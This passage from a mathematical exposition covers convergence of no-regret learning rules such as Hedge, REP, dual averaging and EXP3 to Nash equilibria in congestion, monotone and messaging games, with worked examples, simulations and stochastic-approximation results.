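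Dividing by the sum of the steps gives a bound on the average regret. With steps of 1/t, the squares have a finite sum and the steps add up to about log T, so the average regret is at most of order 1/log T. With steps of 1/√t, the squares add up to about log T and the steps to about 2√T, so the bound is of order (log T)/√T. The table shows the bounds for the two-route game with an even start, where ρ = 2.

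| Steps | Bound on average regret after 1,000 rounds | After 1,000,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1/t | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| 1/√t | 0.053 | 0.0025 |

The manuscript of the journal article states the convergence of Hedge only for steps whose squares have a finite sum. This condition excludes steps of 1/√t, but the proof does not need it. The manuscript's appendix shows that Σγ_t²/Σγ_t tends to zero whenever the steps decrease to zero and have an infinite sum. Once the steps fall below some small ε, each γ_t² is at most εγ_t, and the earlier rounds become negligible as the total weight grows. The average regret therefore vanishes for all such steps. Controlling Hedge's errors in approximating the replicator equation also requires only that the steps tend to zero. *Robust Convergence of Distributed Routing with Heterogeneous Population Dynamics* (Krichene and Bayen, 2014) states the theorem for approximate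 replicator rules without any condition on the squares. The abstract of the 2015 article mentions only a sublinear discounted regret and the approximation of the replicator equation.

REP satisfies a similar bound, −ρ log π_min + ρΣγ_t², if no step size exceeds 1/2. The derivation is the same except that log(1 + γr) ≥ γr − γ² replaces Hoeffding's lemma, where r = (ℓ̄ − ℓ_a)/ρ lies between −1 and 1. REP is therefore also a no-regret algorithm, although the step-size term in its bound is up to eight times as large as in Hedge's.

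### The proof that play converges

Suppose that the population state follows an approximate replicator rule and that its average discounted regret vanishes. The path through the successive states is then an asymptotic pseudo-trajectory of the replicator equation, so its limit points form an internally chain transitive set L. The potential V decreases along solutions of the equation except at stationary points, where it takes only finitely many values. By the general argument for such functions, L contains only stationary points, and V is equal to a constant v on L.

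Since V is continuous, V(x_t) tends to v. The average of V(x_t) with weights γ_t also tends to v, because the sum of the weights grows without limit and the share belonging to any fixed set of early rounds tends to zero. By the convexity of V, as before, this average exceeds V*, the minimum of V, by at most the population's average regret. That regret tends to zero, so the average also tends to V*, and v = V*. Every limit point therefore minimises V and is a Nash equilibrium, and the distance from x_t to the set of equilibria tends to zero.

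In the two-route game, the replicator equation leaves three possible limits for V(x_t): 1, 1/2 and 1/3. The average regret would be at least 2/3 if V(x_t) tended to 1, and at least 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6 if it tended to 1/2. Under a no-regret rule, V(x_t) must therefore tend to 1/3, its value at equilibrium.

Krichene, Drighes and Bayen, in *Convergence of online learning dynamics in routing games*, show that under a no-regret rule, play converges to the equilibria if V(x_t) converges to any value. The altered Hedge rule that sends everyone to route 1 on days 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on fails this condition, because V jumps back to 1/2 on each of those days. Approximating the replicator equation rules out such jumps.

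One way for V(x_t) to converge is to fall in every round from some time on, as Krichene and Bayen point out. Hedge has this property when all players in a single population share the same strategy, so that x_t = π_t. Multiply the logarithmic form of the Hedge step by the change in each share and add up over the actions. The soft average drops out, because the changes sum to zero, and what remains is

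Σ_a ℓ_a(x_t)(x_{t+1,a} − x_{t,a}) = −(ρ/γ_t) (D(x_{t+1}‖x_t) + D(x_t‖x_{t+1})).

The left-hand side is the change in V to first order. By Pinsker's inequality, the two relative entropies together are at least d², where d is the sum of the absolute changes in the shares. Since the costs have bounded slopes, the actual change in V exceeds the first-order change by at most Cd² for some constant C. So once γ_t is below ρ/C, V falls in every round in which the state moves.

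In the two-route game C is 3/8, so V falls for every step below 16/3. Starting from x = 0.1 with steps of 1/t, the first values of V are 0.815, 0.651, 0.571 and 0.525. For Hedge with exact losses, this descent and the regret bound prove convergence without chain transitivity. Rules whose errors can repeatedly raise V, as random errors do, still require the longer argument.

Both arguments show that play approaches the set of equilibria, which may contain many states. Krichene (2016), in *Continuous and Discrete Dynamics For Online Learning and Convex Optimization*, gives an example with three resources and four actions, where the third and fourth actions are the same bundle. At equilibrium, a share of 0.757 uses the first action, nobody uses the second, and the remaining 0.243 can be split in any way between the two identical actions. These actions always have equal losses, so neither Hedge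 nor the replicator equation changes the ratio between their shares. Krichene starts the replicator equation from the shares 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4, so the ratio stays at 1 to 4 and the final shares of the identical actions are about 0.049 and 0.194. Solutions that start from interior states with a different ratio end at other equilibria.

### A proof for Hedge without the regret bound

For Hedge, one can also show that every limit point is an equilibrium by following the ratio between the shares of two actions. As before, all limit points are stationary. The next step is to show that each action's loss is the same at every limit point.

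Stationary points that use the same set of actions are equilibria of the smaller game containing only those actions, so V is constant on the line segment between any two of them. V is a sum of convex terms, one for each resource, and such a sum can be constant along a segment only if every term is linear there. The cost of each resource is therefore constant along the segment. The loss of an action is the sum of the costs of its resources, so every action, including those outside the set, has the same loss at both ends.

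Each set of actions in use thus allows only one list of losses. There are finitely many such sets, so the losses take finitely many values across all stationary points. The set L of limit points is connected because the changes in the state from round to round shrink to zero. A continuous function that takes finitely many values on a connected set is constant, so each action a has a single loss λ_a on all of L.

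Suppose that some limit point y is not a Nash equilibrium. Then an action p in use at y has a higher loss there than another action q of the same population, so λ_p > λ_q. Late states are all close to L. From some round on, the loss of p therefore exceeds the loss of q by at least d = (λ_p − λ_q)/2 in every round. Under Hedge,

log(x_{t+1,q}/x_{t+1,p}) = log(x_{t,q}/x_{t,p}) + γ_t (ℓ_p(x_t) − ℓ_q(x_t))/ρ,

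because the rescaling affects both shares equally. The logarithm of the ratio rises by at least γ_t d/ρ in each of these rounds. Since the steps have an infinite sum, it grows without limit. The share of q cannot exceed 1, so the share of p must tend to zero, which contradicts the fact that p is in use at the limit point y.

The argument requires q to start with a positive share, because zero has no logarithm. It would fail if the losses varied over L, because play could then stay for long periods near states where p is better than q, and the ratio could fall back. The argument also works for REP and any other rule in which the error in an action's share is at most that share times a quantity that tends to zero.

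Convergence can still be extremely slow. Suppose that all but one in a million drivers start on route 1. The logarithm of the ratio of route 2's share to route 1's share starts at −13.8 and rises by about γ_t/2 per round. Route 1's share falls to 0.9 after about 24 units of clock time, which is about 160 rounds with steps of 1/√t and about 15 billion with steps of 1/t.

### Why other replicator rules need low regret

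An approximate replicator rule does not have this guarantee in general. If all drivers start on route 1 and follow REP, they stay there forever. The errors are zero, so the rule satisfies the definition, and V stays at 1/2. Each driver has loss 1 per round, while the empty route 2 has loss 0, so her regret grows by 1 per round. This does not contradict the regret bound, which is infinite when π_min is zero.

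Requiring a positive start does not solve the problem. Suppose drivers ignore the delays and take route 2 with probability 1/(t + 1) on day t. With steps of 1/t, this rule also belongs to the class. The replicator rate for two actions is at most the product of their probabilities, so here it is at most 1/(t + 1). The change in the probability divided by the step is also at most 1/(t + 1). The error is therefore at most 2/(t + 1) for any delays, and it tends to zero. Both routes are always in use, yet play converges to x = 1, where route 2 is empty and has no delay. The argument with ratios does not cover this rule because the error in the share of route 2 is of the same size as the share itself.

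The definition allows such a rule because solutions of the replicator equation move very slowly near a corner, so a rule that ignores the losses can stay close to them there. The average regret of these drivers tends to 1, so the rule is not a no-regret rule.

The instability of corners like this one is not enough to prove convergence to Nash equilibria, because it describes only solutions without errors. Krichene proves that, with one population and differentiable losses, every stationary point that is not a Nash equilibrium is unstable under the replicator equation. At x = 1, for example, a small share on route 2 grows at a rate of 1/2 and doubles about every 1.4 units of time. But in the example with the scheduled probabilities, small errors in a consistent direction cancel this growth in every round.

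### A simulation with two populations

Krichene and colleagues illustrate the theorem on their network of nine links and two populations, each of which starts with an even split over its three routes. At this split, the first population's loss is 2.33 on the direct route, 2.39 on the route through junctions v4 and v5, and 0.56 on the route through v5 alone. The step sizes are γ_t = 20/(10 + t), starting at t = 0, so the first is 2. With ρ set to the largest possible loss in this network, 6.83, the first Hedge step changes the first population's shares from one third each to 0.27, 0.27 and 0.46.

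These steps shrink like 1/t but are up to twenty times as large. After 100 rounds they add up to about 49, compared with 5.2 for steps of 1/t, so the population covers far more clock time in the same number of rounds. Krichene and colleagues report that play can oscillate at first if the initial steps are large, but settles at the equilibrium as they shrink. The losses on the used routes converge to a common value for each population, and the simulated regrets fit the theory. REP behaves similarly, although the steps exceed the maximum of 1/2 allowed by its regret bound until t = 30. Exceeding it early does not change where play converges, as long as all shares remain positive, because the proof concerns only late rounds.

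At the equilibrium they report, the second population's shares are 0.223, 0.053 and 0.724. They mislabel the loss of 2.00 as that of the first population's route through v4 and v5. That route carries a share of 0.187, and the loss belongs to the unused direct route.

All the costs in this network are linear, so we can also solve for the equilibrium by hand. Let a be the first population's share on the route through v4 and v5, and b the second population's share on its route through these junctions. Equal losses within the first population require 4.5a + 3b = 1, and equal losses within the second require 3a + 3.75b = 0.75. The solution is a = 4/21 ≈ 0.190 and b = 1/21 ≈ 0.048, with losses of 1.143 and 1.226 for the two populations. The reported shares differ from the exact ones by at most about 0.005, and the losses on the used routes differ by at most about 0.01 within each population.

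## Other Lyapunov functions: monotone games, stable states and non-convex potentials

In the convergence proof for congestion games, the potential V falls along every solution of the replicator equation, and because V is convex, low regret forces it down to its minimum. Some games have no potential, for example when a lorry delays cars more than a car delays lorries. In these games, the relative entropy from an equilibrium can often serve as the Lyapunov function. In other games, such as the choice between two messaging services, the potential is not convex. V still falls, but play may settle at different equilibria depending on where it starts.

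### Monotone games

A game is monotone if, for any two states x and y,

Σ_a (ℓ_a(x) − ℓ_a(y)) (x_a − y_a) ≥ 0.

Roughly, actions that have more players at x than at y also have higher losses there. The game is strictly monotone if the sum is positive whenever x and y differ. *Stable Games and their Dynamics* (Hofbauer and Sandholm, 2009) calls monotone games stable, and newer work such as *Passivity, No-Regret, and Convergent Learning in Contractive Games* (2025) calls them contractive.

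When the losses are differentiable, checking small moves is enough. If a few players switch from one action to another, the loss of the action they join must rise by at least as much as the loss of the action they leave. When players move between several actions at once, the same must hold for a weighted sum of the changes in loss. Hofbauer and Sandholm call this property "self-defeating externalities".

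A potential game is monotone exactly when its potential is convex. In the two-route game, the sum above equals 3(x − y)², where x and y are the shares on route 1, so the game is strictly monotone. For the two messaging services it is −3(x − y)², so that game is not monotone.

A game can also be strictly monotone without a potential. Suppose that members of a large population are randomly paired to play rock-paper-scissors, and that a player loses 0 if she wins, 2 if she draws and 3 if she is beaten. The expected losses are 2x_R + 3x_P for rock, 2x_P + 3x_S for paper and 2x_S + 3x_R for scissors. The sum in the definition is then half the squared distance between x and y, so the game is strictly monotone. For example, if a small share ε moves from rock to paper, the loss of paper rises by 2ε and that of rock by only ε, which makes paper less attractive relative to rock. To see that the game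 has no potential, let the same share start from equal shares of the three strategies and move gradually from rock to paper, then to scissors and back to rock. At each point, take the loss of the strategy being joined minus the loss of the one being left. These differences add up to −4.5ε² over the loop, but they would add up to zero if the game had a potential, because the potential would return to its starting value.

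Hofbauer and Sandholm point out that small changes to a congestion game usually destroy its potential, because a potential requires exact equalities. Small changes preserve strict monotonicity, which requires only strict inequalities. Smith (1979) and Dafermos (1980) used strict monotonicity to model roads where drivers delay one another unequally. Hofbauer and Sandholm also prove that if every population's losses depend only on the other populations, a monotone game satisfies the monotonicity condition with equality everywhere, so strict monotonicity requires players to affect losses within their own population.

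Monotonicity gives each equilibrium x* a property that holds at every state. The variational inequality says that Σ_a ℓ_a(x*)(x_a − x*_a) is never negative. Adding the monotonicity condition for x and x* replaces the frozen losses by the current ones:

g(x) = Σ_a ℓ_a(x) (x_a − x*_a) ≥ 0 for every state x.

This is the Minty inequality. g(x) is the average loss in the population minus the expected loss of a player who draws her action from x*. The inequality means that such a player does at least as well as the average, however far the population is from equilibrium.

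In any game, a state x* that satisfies the Minty inequality is a Nash equilibrium. Applying the inequality at a state a small fraction ε of the way from x* to some state y, dividing by ε and letting ε tend to zero gives the variational inequality at x*. In a monotone game the equilibria are therefore exactly the states that satisfy the Minty inequality, and since the inequality is linear in x*, they form a convex set. In a strictly monotone game, g is positive everywhere except at x*, so there is only one equilibrium.

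### Relative entropy in place of the potential

The relative entropy D(x*‖x) = Σ_a x*_a log(x*_a/x_a) is zero only at x*, and it becomes infinite if an action that x* uses dies out. Along the replicator equation,

dD/dt = −Σ_a x*_a (ℓ̄(x) − ℓ_a(x))/ρ = −g(x)/ρ.

In a monotone game D therefore never rises, and in a strictly monotone game it falls at every state except x*.

For Hedge, we can use the logarithmic form of the update, log(x′_a/x_a) = γ(ℓ̃ − ℓ_a(x))/ρ, where x′ is the next state and ℓ̃ is the soft average of the losses. Multiplying by −x*_a and adding up over the actions gives

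D(x*‖x′) − D(x*‖x) = (γ/ρ) (Σ_a x*_a ℓ_a(x) − ℓ̃).

The soft average is at most ργ/8 below the average loss ℓ̄(x), so

D(x*‖x′) ≤ D(x*‖x) − (γ/ρ) g(x) + γ²/8.

This inequality holds in every game and for every reference state x*, and summing it over the rounds gives the regret bound for Hedge again. In the two-route game with γ = 1, one step from x = 0.1 to 0.206 lowers D from 0.934 to 0.493, while the inequality guarantees only that D falls to 0.577 or below.

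Suppose the game is strictly monotone, every action starts with a positive share, and the steps vanish. Fix a small δ > 0. The states with D ≥ δ lie at least some fixed distance from x*, and g has a positive minimum c over all states at least that far away. Once γ is below 4c/ρ, D falls by at least γc/(2ρ) in every round that starts with D ≥ δ. The steps have an infinite sum and D cannot become negative, so D eventually drops below δ. After that, a single round can raise D by at most γ²/8, and D falls again whenever it is above δ. Since γ²/8 tends to zero and δ is arbitrary, D tends to zero and play converges to x*.

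This proof does not use limit sets or require the squares of the steps to have a finite sum. It also applies to the rock-paper-scissors game, where V does not exist. Near the equilibrium, which puts one third on each action, solutions of the replicator equation spiral inwards. Each turn takes about 21.8 units of time and brings the state about 70% closer to the equilibrium. The first turn takes about 120 rounds with steps of 1/√t, but with steps of 1/t every turn multiplies the number of rounds played so far by nearly three billion.

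The same inequality strengthens the theorem for congestion games, which shows only that play approaches the set of equilibria. By convexity, g(x) is at least V(x) − V* for every equilibrium x*. If the squares of the steps have a finite sum, the total increase in D(x*‖x_t) is finite, so D(x*‖x_t) converges for every equilibrium x*. Some equilibrium y is a limit point of play, so D(y‖x_t) tends to zero along a subsequence of rounds. Because D(y‖x_t) converges, it tends to zero over all rounds. Hedge with steps of 1/t therefore converges to a single equilibrium, even if the game has infinitely many. This argument does not cover steps of 1/√t, because their squares have an infinite sum.

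In a potential game, V decreases under every adjustment rule with positive correlation, meaning that the population always moves towards lower losses. Monotone games have no single function that decreases under all these rules, so Hofbauer and Sandholm build a different one for each rule. In the table, k_a is the amount by which the loss of action a is below the average, or zero if it is not below the average, and [·]₊ replaces a negative number with zero.

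| Rule | Function that falls in a monotone game |
|---|---|
| Replicator equation | D(x*‖x) |
| Players switch to the best response to the current state | average loss minus smallest loss |
| Brown and von Neumann's rule | ½ Σ_a k_a² |
| Smith's rule: players switch from a to b at a rate equal to the loss they save | ½ Σ_a Σ_b x_a [ℓ_a − ℓ_b]₊² |

The convergence result for the replicator equation is the weakest of the four because it requires strict monotonicity, whereas the other three rules reach the set of equilibria in every monotone game with continuously differentiable losses.

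Positive correlation does not guarantee convergence in monotone games. Hofbauer and Sandholm show this with standard rock-paper-scissors, where the gain from a win equals the loss from a defeat. The direction in which losses fall fastest is always at right angles to the line towards the equilibrium, so a rule with positive correlation may keep moving slightly outwards. In their example, players choose actions with below-average losses, but they nearly stop choosing an action when the action it beats is doing well. Play then cycles from many starting points. They rule out such cycles by requiring the rates at which players choose the actions to be the partial derivatives of a single function. In the same game, the movement averaged around any circle centred on the equilibrium then points inwards.

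### Averages in every monotone game

If a game is monotone but not strictly so, g can be zero far from equilibrium, and D may then never fall. Low regret still controls the average state. For any state y, the regret R_T is at least

Σ_{t≤T} γ_t Σ_a ℓ_a(x_t) (x_{t,a} − y_a),

because drawing actions with the probabilities y does no better than the best fixed action. By monotonicity, replacing ℓ_a(x_t) by ℓ_a(y) can only lower this sum. The losses no longer depend on t, so we can average the states. With x̂_T for the weighted average of the first T states,

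Σ_a ℓ_a(y) (x̂_{T,a} − y_a) ≤ R_T/Σ_{t≤T} γ_t.

In the limit, the right-hand side is at most zero, so every limit point of the average satisfies the Minty inequality for every y and is therefore a Nash equilibrium.

Hadikhanloo and colleagues note that the argument works for any no-regret algorithm. It resembles the proof for convex potentials. With a convex potential, however, low regret also brings the state close to equilibrium on most rounds. But in a game that is only monotone, the state can stay at the same distance from equilibrium forever while its average converges.

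### Evolutionarily stable states

If g is positive only near an equilibrium, the entropy argument still shows that play converges when it starts close enough. John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced this local condition in 1973, as evolutionary stability, to describe animal populations that rare mutants cannot invade.

Suppose a small share δ of newcomers joins a population in state x*, with their actions distributed as in some other state y. The state x* is evolutionarily stable if, for every such y and all small enough δ, the newcomers lose more on average than the original population. For continuous losses, this is equivalent to g(x) > 0 at every state x ≠ x* near x*. In a strictly monotone game, the unique equilibrium is evolutionarily stable even against large groups of newcomers.

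Both pure conventions in the messaging game are evolutionarily stable. The losses are 2 − 2x for service A and 1 + x for service B, where x is the share on A. For x* = 1, where everyone is on A, g(x) = (1 − x)(3x − 1), which is positive between 1/3 and 1. For x* = 0, g(x) = x(1 − 3x), which is positive between 0 and 1/3. For the mixed equilibrium x* = 1/3, g(x) = −3(x − 1/3)², so the relative entropy from that equilibrium rises along every solution that starts near it.

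More generally, a state in which all players use one action a is evolutionarily stable if every other action is strictly worse there. Near this state, every term with b ≠ a in g(x) = Σ_b x_b(ℓ_b(x) − ℓ_a(x)) is nonnegative, and at least one is positive unless everyone uses a.

Hedge converges locally if its steps are small enough from the start. Let ε be small enough that g is positive wherever D(x*‖x) ≤ ε, except at x*. Where D is between ε/2 and ε, g has a positive minimum, so a small enough step lowers D. Where D is below ε/2, a step of size γ raises D by at most γ²/8, so D stays at or below ε if γ² ≤ 4ε. If the first step meets both conditions and the steps decrease, play that starts in the region D ≤ ε never leaves it, and the earlier proof shows that it converges to x*. A larger early step could carry play out of the region.

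A population game with linear losses, such as random matching in pairs, is strictly monotone if it has an evolutionarily stable state x* that uses every action. Hofbauer and Sandholm derive this from the definition. All actions have the same loss at x*, so g(x) equals the sum in the definition of monotonicity. Because losses are linear, the sign of g in each direction from x* is the same near x* as far away. Convergence from nearby states then implies convergence from every starting state that uses every action.

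Mixed equilibria of finite games are much less stable. Mertikopoulos, Hsieh and Cevher (2022), in *A Unified Stochastic Approximation Framework for Learning in Games*, define variational stability, the counterpart of evolutionary stability for finitely many players. In a finite game where players may randomise, a strategy profile is variationally stable only if it is a strict equilibrium, in which each player has a single best action. This is because a player's own probabilities do not affect the losses of her actions. If she is indifferent between two actions at an equilibrium, she can shift probability from one to the other while the other players keep their strategies, and g stays at zero. In a population, however, a shift towards route 1 makes route 1 slower, which is why the mixed state x = 2/3 is stable. Abbadi, Laraki and Mertikopoulos (2026), in *What Preferences Can—and Cannot—Predict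 in Multi-Agent Online Learning*, recall that for a broad family of rules that includes Hedge, the strict equilibria of a finite game are exactly the points that are stable and attract nearby play.

### Two ways to shrink a step

Papers on Hedge use two different rules whose steps shrink, and they coincide only when the step is constant. The Hedge rule for congestion games gives each round's losses their own weight and never changes it:

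x_{t+1,a} ∝ x_{1,a} exp(−Σ_{s≤t} γ_s ℓ_a(x_s)/ρ).

The alternative adds up all past losses with equal weight and multiplies the whole sum by a falling rate η_t:

x_{t+1,a} ∝ exp(−η_t Σ_{s≤t} ℓ_a(x_s)/ρ).

This is the variant that can raise V even when both routes are equally fast. Hadikhanloo and colleagues study it under the name dual averaging, together with versions that use penalties other than entropy. In machine learning it is also called "follow the regularized leader".

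To compare the rules, divide the logarithm of x_{t+1,a} by η_t, divide the logarithm of x_{t,a} by η_{t−1}, and subtract. The accumulated losses cancel except for the newest one. With δ_t = 1/η_t − 1/η_{t−1}, the result is

log x_{t+1,a} = log x_{t,a} − η_t (ℓ_a(x_t)/ρ + δ_t log x_{t,a}) + a constant,

where the constant is the same for all actions. This is an ordinary Hedge step of size η_t, except that each action's loss contains an extra term ρδ_t log x_{t,a}. The logarithm is negative and largest in size for rare actions, so the term makes rare actions look better and pulls the population towards equal shares. The pull arises because lowering η_t shrinks all the accumulated differences between actions, including those that earlier rounds built up.

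For η_t of order t^(−β), δ_t is of order t^(β−1). It tends to zero if β is below 1, and the extra term then disappears. With η_t = 1/(εt), however, δ_t equals ε in every round. Play then follows Hedge in a modified game, where the loss of action a is ℓ_a(x) + ρε log x_a. At an equilibrium of that game these losses are equal for all actions, so

x_a ∝ exp(−ℓ_a(x)/(ρε)).

This is a logit equilibrium, in which every action is in use and actions with lower losses are more common. If the original game is monotone, the modified game is strictly monotone, so it has exactly one logit equilibrium, and play converges to it by the relative entropy argument. As ε tends to zero, limit points of logit equilibria are Nash equilibria of the original game.

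In the two-route game, Hedge with weights γ_t = 1/t converges to a share of 2/3 on route 1. The falling rate η_t = 1/t instead leads to a share of about 0.545, where the losses on routes 1 and 2 are 0.545 and 0.909. With η_t = 10/t, the share ends at about 0.631. The logit is η_t times the accumulated loss difference divided by ρ, and it has to stay at a positive value to keep more drivers on route 1 than on route 2. If η_t falls like 1/t, the accumulated difference must therefore grow in proportion to t. This requires route 1 to be faster by the same amount every day, so the regret of drivers on route 2 never fades.

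With η_t = 1/√t, the accumulated difference only needs to grow like √t, so the daily difference can shrink. The share on route 1 then falls short of 2/3 by about 0.23/√t. After 10,000 days the shortfall is about 0.002.

Hadikhanloo and colleagues prove the general results with a version of the entropy inequality, adapted to the falling rate. With n actions, it reads

D(x*‖x_{t+1})/η_t ≤ D(x*‖x_t)/η_{t−1} − g(x_t)/ρ + δ_t log n + η_{t−1}/8.

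The last two terms arise from the falling rate and the discrete steps. Both must tend to zero for g to dominate whenever play is away from x*.

Their discrete-time theorem requires that η_t decrease to zero and that 1/η_t − 1/η_{t−1} tend to zero. If some equilibrium satisfies g(x) > 0 at every other state, play converges to it from any start. Play that starts close enough to an evolutionarily stable state converges to it if η_t and δ_t are small from the beginning. As a corollary, play in strictly monotone games converges for every rate proportional to t^(−β) with 0 < β < 1. For monotone games that are not strictly monotone, they prove that the time average of play converges when the rate is proportional to 1/√t.

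In continuous time, the term η_{t−1}/8 disappears and the learning rate need not shrink. With a constant rate, Hadikhanloo and colleagues show that play converges in strictly monotone games and that its time average converges in all monotone games. A falling rate also works if tη_t tends to infinity. They also state a theorem for potential games with a constant rate, based on V falling whenever the state moves. For the replicator equation, this argument shows only that play approaches stationary points, so a further step must rule out those that are not equilibria.

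The falling-rate rule converges in congestion games, although V can rise along the way. The extra term changes each share by at most a constant times η_tδ_t per round, because x_a log x_a is bounded. If δ_t tends to zero, the rule is therefore an approximate replicator rule with steps η_t, and V(x_t) converges to one of finitely many values. Summing the inequality above bounds the unweighted regret by ρ(log n)/η_T plus ρ/8 times the sum of the rates. This bound divided by T tends to zero, so the limit of V(x_t) must be its minimum.

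### Potentials that are not convex

If V is not convex, part of the proof for congestion games still holds. V still decreases along the replicator equation, and if V is smooth enough, its values on the stationary points contain no interval, by Sard's theorem. The limit points of any approximate replicator rule are therefore stationary, and V(x_t) converges. For Hedge with exact losses, V eventually decreases in every round in which the state moves, because the calculation for congestion games used only the bounded slopes of the costs.

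If Hedge starts with every action in use and converges to a single state y, then y is a Nash equilibrium. The ratio argument from congestion games still shows this, because an action with a higher loss than another at y would die out.

If the stationary points are isolated, play converges to a single state, because the set of limit points is connected. If they form a continuum and V is not convex, the losses can vary along the continuum, and the ratio argument no longer shows that every limit point is an equilibrium.

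In congestion games, the no-regret condition excludes stationary points that are not equilibria. With a non-convex potential, it may still allow equilibria that don't minimize the potential. In the messaging game, V equals 0 when everyone uses B, 1/6 at the mixed equilibrium and −1/2 when everyone uses A. A population that stays at any of these states has zero regret, because no fixed service would have been better. V can therefore converge to any of these values under no-regret play, although only −1/2 is its minimum.

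The starting point determines which equilibrium Hedge reaches. With ρ = 2, the logit of the share x on A changes by γ(3x − 1)/2 in each round. The share always falls when it is below 1/3 and always rises when it is above 1/3, so it never crosses 1/3. A population that starts with 30% on A ends up entirely on B, where everyone loses 1 a day. Everyone would lose nothing if the whole population were on A, but no player can bring that about alone.

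### Why play leaves unstable equilibria

A population that starts with exactly 1/3 on A stays there under Hedge, since both services have the same loss. Any small deviation grows. The replicator equation for this game is

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(3x − 1)/2,

and near x = 1/3 its solutions move away from the equilibrium like e^(t/3). Random errors make it hard to stay at such a point, but errors of the wrong kind can also hold a process there. *A survey of random processes with reinforcement*, by Robin Pemantle, notes that one can easily construct a stochastic approximation that converges to a repelling state with positive probability. A theorem about avoiding these states must therefore make assumptions about the errors.

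Pemantle proved such a theorem in 1990. Its one-dimensional form assumes that the steps are 1/t and the errors have zero conditional mean. It also assumes that, near the state p, the differential equation moves the process away from p on both sides, and that the average sizes of the errors' upward and downward parts stay between two positive bounds. The probability that the process converges to p is then zero. Unlike Ljung's earlier result, this does not require solutions to leave p exponentially fast.

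The proof shows that, at every time and whatever has happened so far, the process has at least a fixed positive probability of not converging to p. This is enough, because if the process could converge to p with positive probability, then late in some runs convergence would be almost certain. After round n, the remaining errors have a total variance of order Σ_{t≥n} 1/t² ≈ 1/n, so with some fixed probability they carry the process a distance of order 1/√n from p. From there, the differential equation pushes it further away. The total of the later errors is typically also of order 1/√n, so with another fixed probability they do not bring the process even halfway back.

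The theorem applies to the messaging game if random shocks, such as an outage at one service, change the losses that everyone observes. At x = 1/3 these shocks move the population's share in both directions, because x(1 − x) = 2/9 is positive. With steps of 1/t, play converges to 1/3 with probability zero, and everyone ends up on the same service.

A similar process can occur without outages. Suppose people join one of two services one at a time, and each newcomer asks three randomly chosen users and joins the service that most of them use. If x is the share on one service, its expected change is proportional to x(1 − x)(2x − 1), so once the split is uneven, the larger share grows on average. Pemantle describes this as an urn from which one draws three balls and then adds one of the majority colour, and he concludes that the share tends to 0 or 1 with probability one. Because newcomers ask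 random users, the errors do not vanish near the even split.

Play can still take a long time to leave the neighbourhood of an unstable equilibrium. With steps of 1/t, a deviation from 1/3 in the messaging game grows only like t^(1/3). If the share is 0.001 away from 1/3 after 1,000 rounds, the gap takes about a billion rounds to reach 0.1, unless later errors widen it faster.

With more than two actions, a state may repel in some directions and attract in others. *On Gradient-Based Learning in Continuous Games* (2018) states a version of Pemantle's theorem for this case. The theorem requires steps of order t^(−a) with 1/2 < a ≤ 1, bounded errors, and an average error of at least some fixed size in every direction. *Learning with minimal information in continuous games* (2018) uses a weaker condition from Brandière and Duflo, which requires the errors to act only in the unstable direction.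 *Non-convergence to unstable equilibriums for continuous-time and discrete-time stochastic processes* (2023) corrects some of Brandière and Duflo's theorems and extends the results to continuous time. Benaïm's notes cover larger repelling sets, such as unstable periodic orbits.

Like Ljung's result, these theorems do not apply at the corners of a population game, where the errors in an action's share shrink along with the share. To show that play leaves a corner that is not an equilibrium, we still need low regret or the ratio argument for Hedge.

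## Noisy feedback, unequal learners and speed

The convergence proof for Hedge in congestion games assumes that every player sees the exact loss of every action, including those she did not take, and that the members of a population start with the same probabilities and use the same step sizes. Real drivers mostly know only their own travel times, and some react faster than others. The proof also does not show how long play takes to settle.

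### Learning from one's own loss

Suppose a driver with mixed strategy π takes one action and learns only its loss. This is called bandit feedback, after the slot machines known as one-armed bandits. Hedge requires a loss for every action, and the usual substitute is the importance-weighted estimate:

ℓ̂_b = ℓ_b/π_b if b is the action she took, and 0 otherwise.

She takes b with probability π_b, so the estimate equals ℓ_b on average. Its mean square is π_b(ℓ_b/π_b)² = ℓ_b²/π_b, which grows without limit as the action becomes rarer. Suppose a route has a loss of 1 and she takes it once in a thousand days. The estimate is 1,000 on that day and 0 on the others. With a step of 0.1 and ρ = 2, that day multiplies the route's weight by e^(−50). She will practically never take it again, even if it later becomes empty.

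The standard remedy is exploration. With a small probability δ, the driver ignores her strategy and picks one of the n actions at random, so she takes action b with probability (1 − δ)π_b + δ/n. If we divide by this probability instead, no estimate can exceed nρ/δ. With two routes and δ = 0.1, the estimate on the unlucky day is about 20, and the route keeps about 37% of its weight. Hedge with these estimates is called EXP3.

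Exploration introduces a bias. If everyone explores, the losses are those at the state (1 − δ)x + δ/n, where x is now the average of the intended strategies. They differ from ℓ(x) by at most a multiple of δ, because the costs have bounded slopes. A fixed δ also keeps some players on actions that nobody uses at equilibrium. In the nine-link network of Krichene and colleagues, a fraction δ/3 of the first population would always take the direct route, which costs 2 even when empty, while the other drivers lose about 1.14. Play can reach such an equilibrium only if δ tends to zero, but the estimates then grow like 1/δ.

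Mertikopoulos and colleagues work out how fast δ may fall. They divide each round's estimate into the true loss, a bias and a random error with zero conditional mean. With step sizes of t^(−a) and exploration δ of t^(−b), the bias is at most of order t^(−b) and the random error at most of order t^b. Over one unit of clock time, the accumulated random error has a mean square of order t^(−a) × t^(2b), so it vanishes if a > 2b. Play is then an asymptotic pseudo-trajectory of the replicator equation. For example, step sizes of 1/√t allow exploration of t^(−0.2).

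Their results on convergence to equilibrium require more. The sum of the steps times the biases must be finite, and so must the sum of the squared steps times the squared sizes of the estimates. These conditions hold when a + b > 1 and a − b > 1/2, so a must be above 3/4. For example, a = 0.9 and b = 0.25 satisfy both. Play then converges with probability one to the equilibrium of any strictly monotone game.

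The same theorem covers minimising a smooth convex function, even one with many minimisers. The Lyapunov function is then the smallest relative entropy D(x*‖x) over all minimisers x*. Applied to V, the theorem shows that Hedge still converges to Nash equilibrium in congestion games when the losses have random errors. If players see the losses of all actions with bounded errors that average zero, any a with 1/2 < a ≤ 1 is enough.

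Bravo, Leslie and Mertikopoulos (2018), in *Bandit learning in concave N-person games*, study players who choose from a continuous range, such as firms that set quantities, and who see only their own payoffs. The players use a version of mirror descent, the family of algorithms that includes Hedge. Under a monotonicity condition, play converges to Nash equilibrium with probability one. The rate nearly matches the best that a single learner could attain with the same feedback.

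### When there are few players

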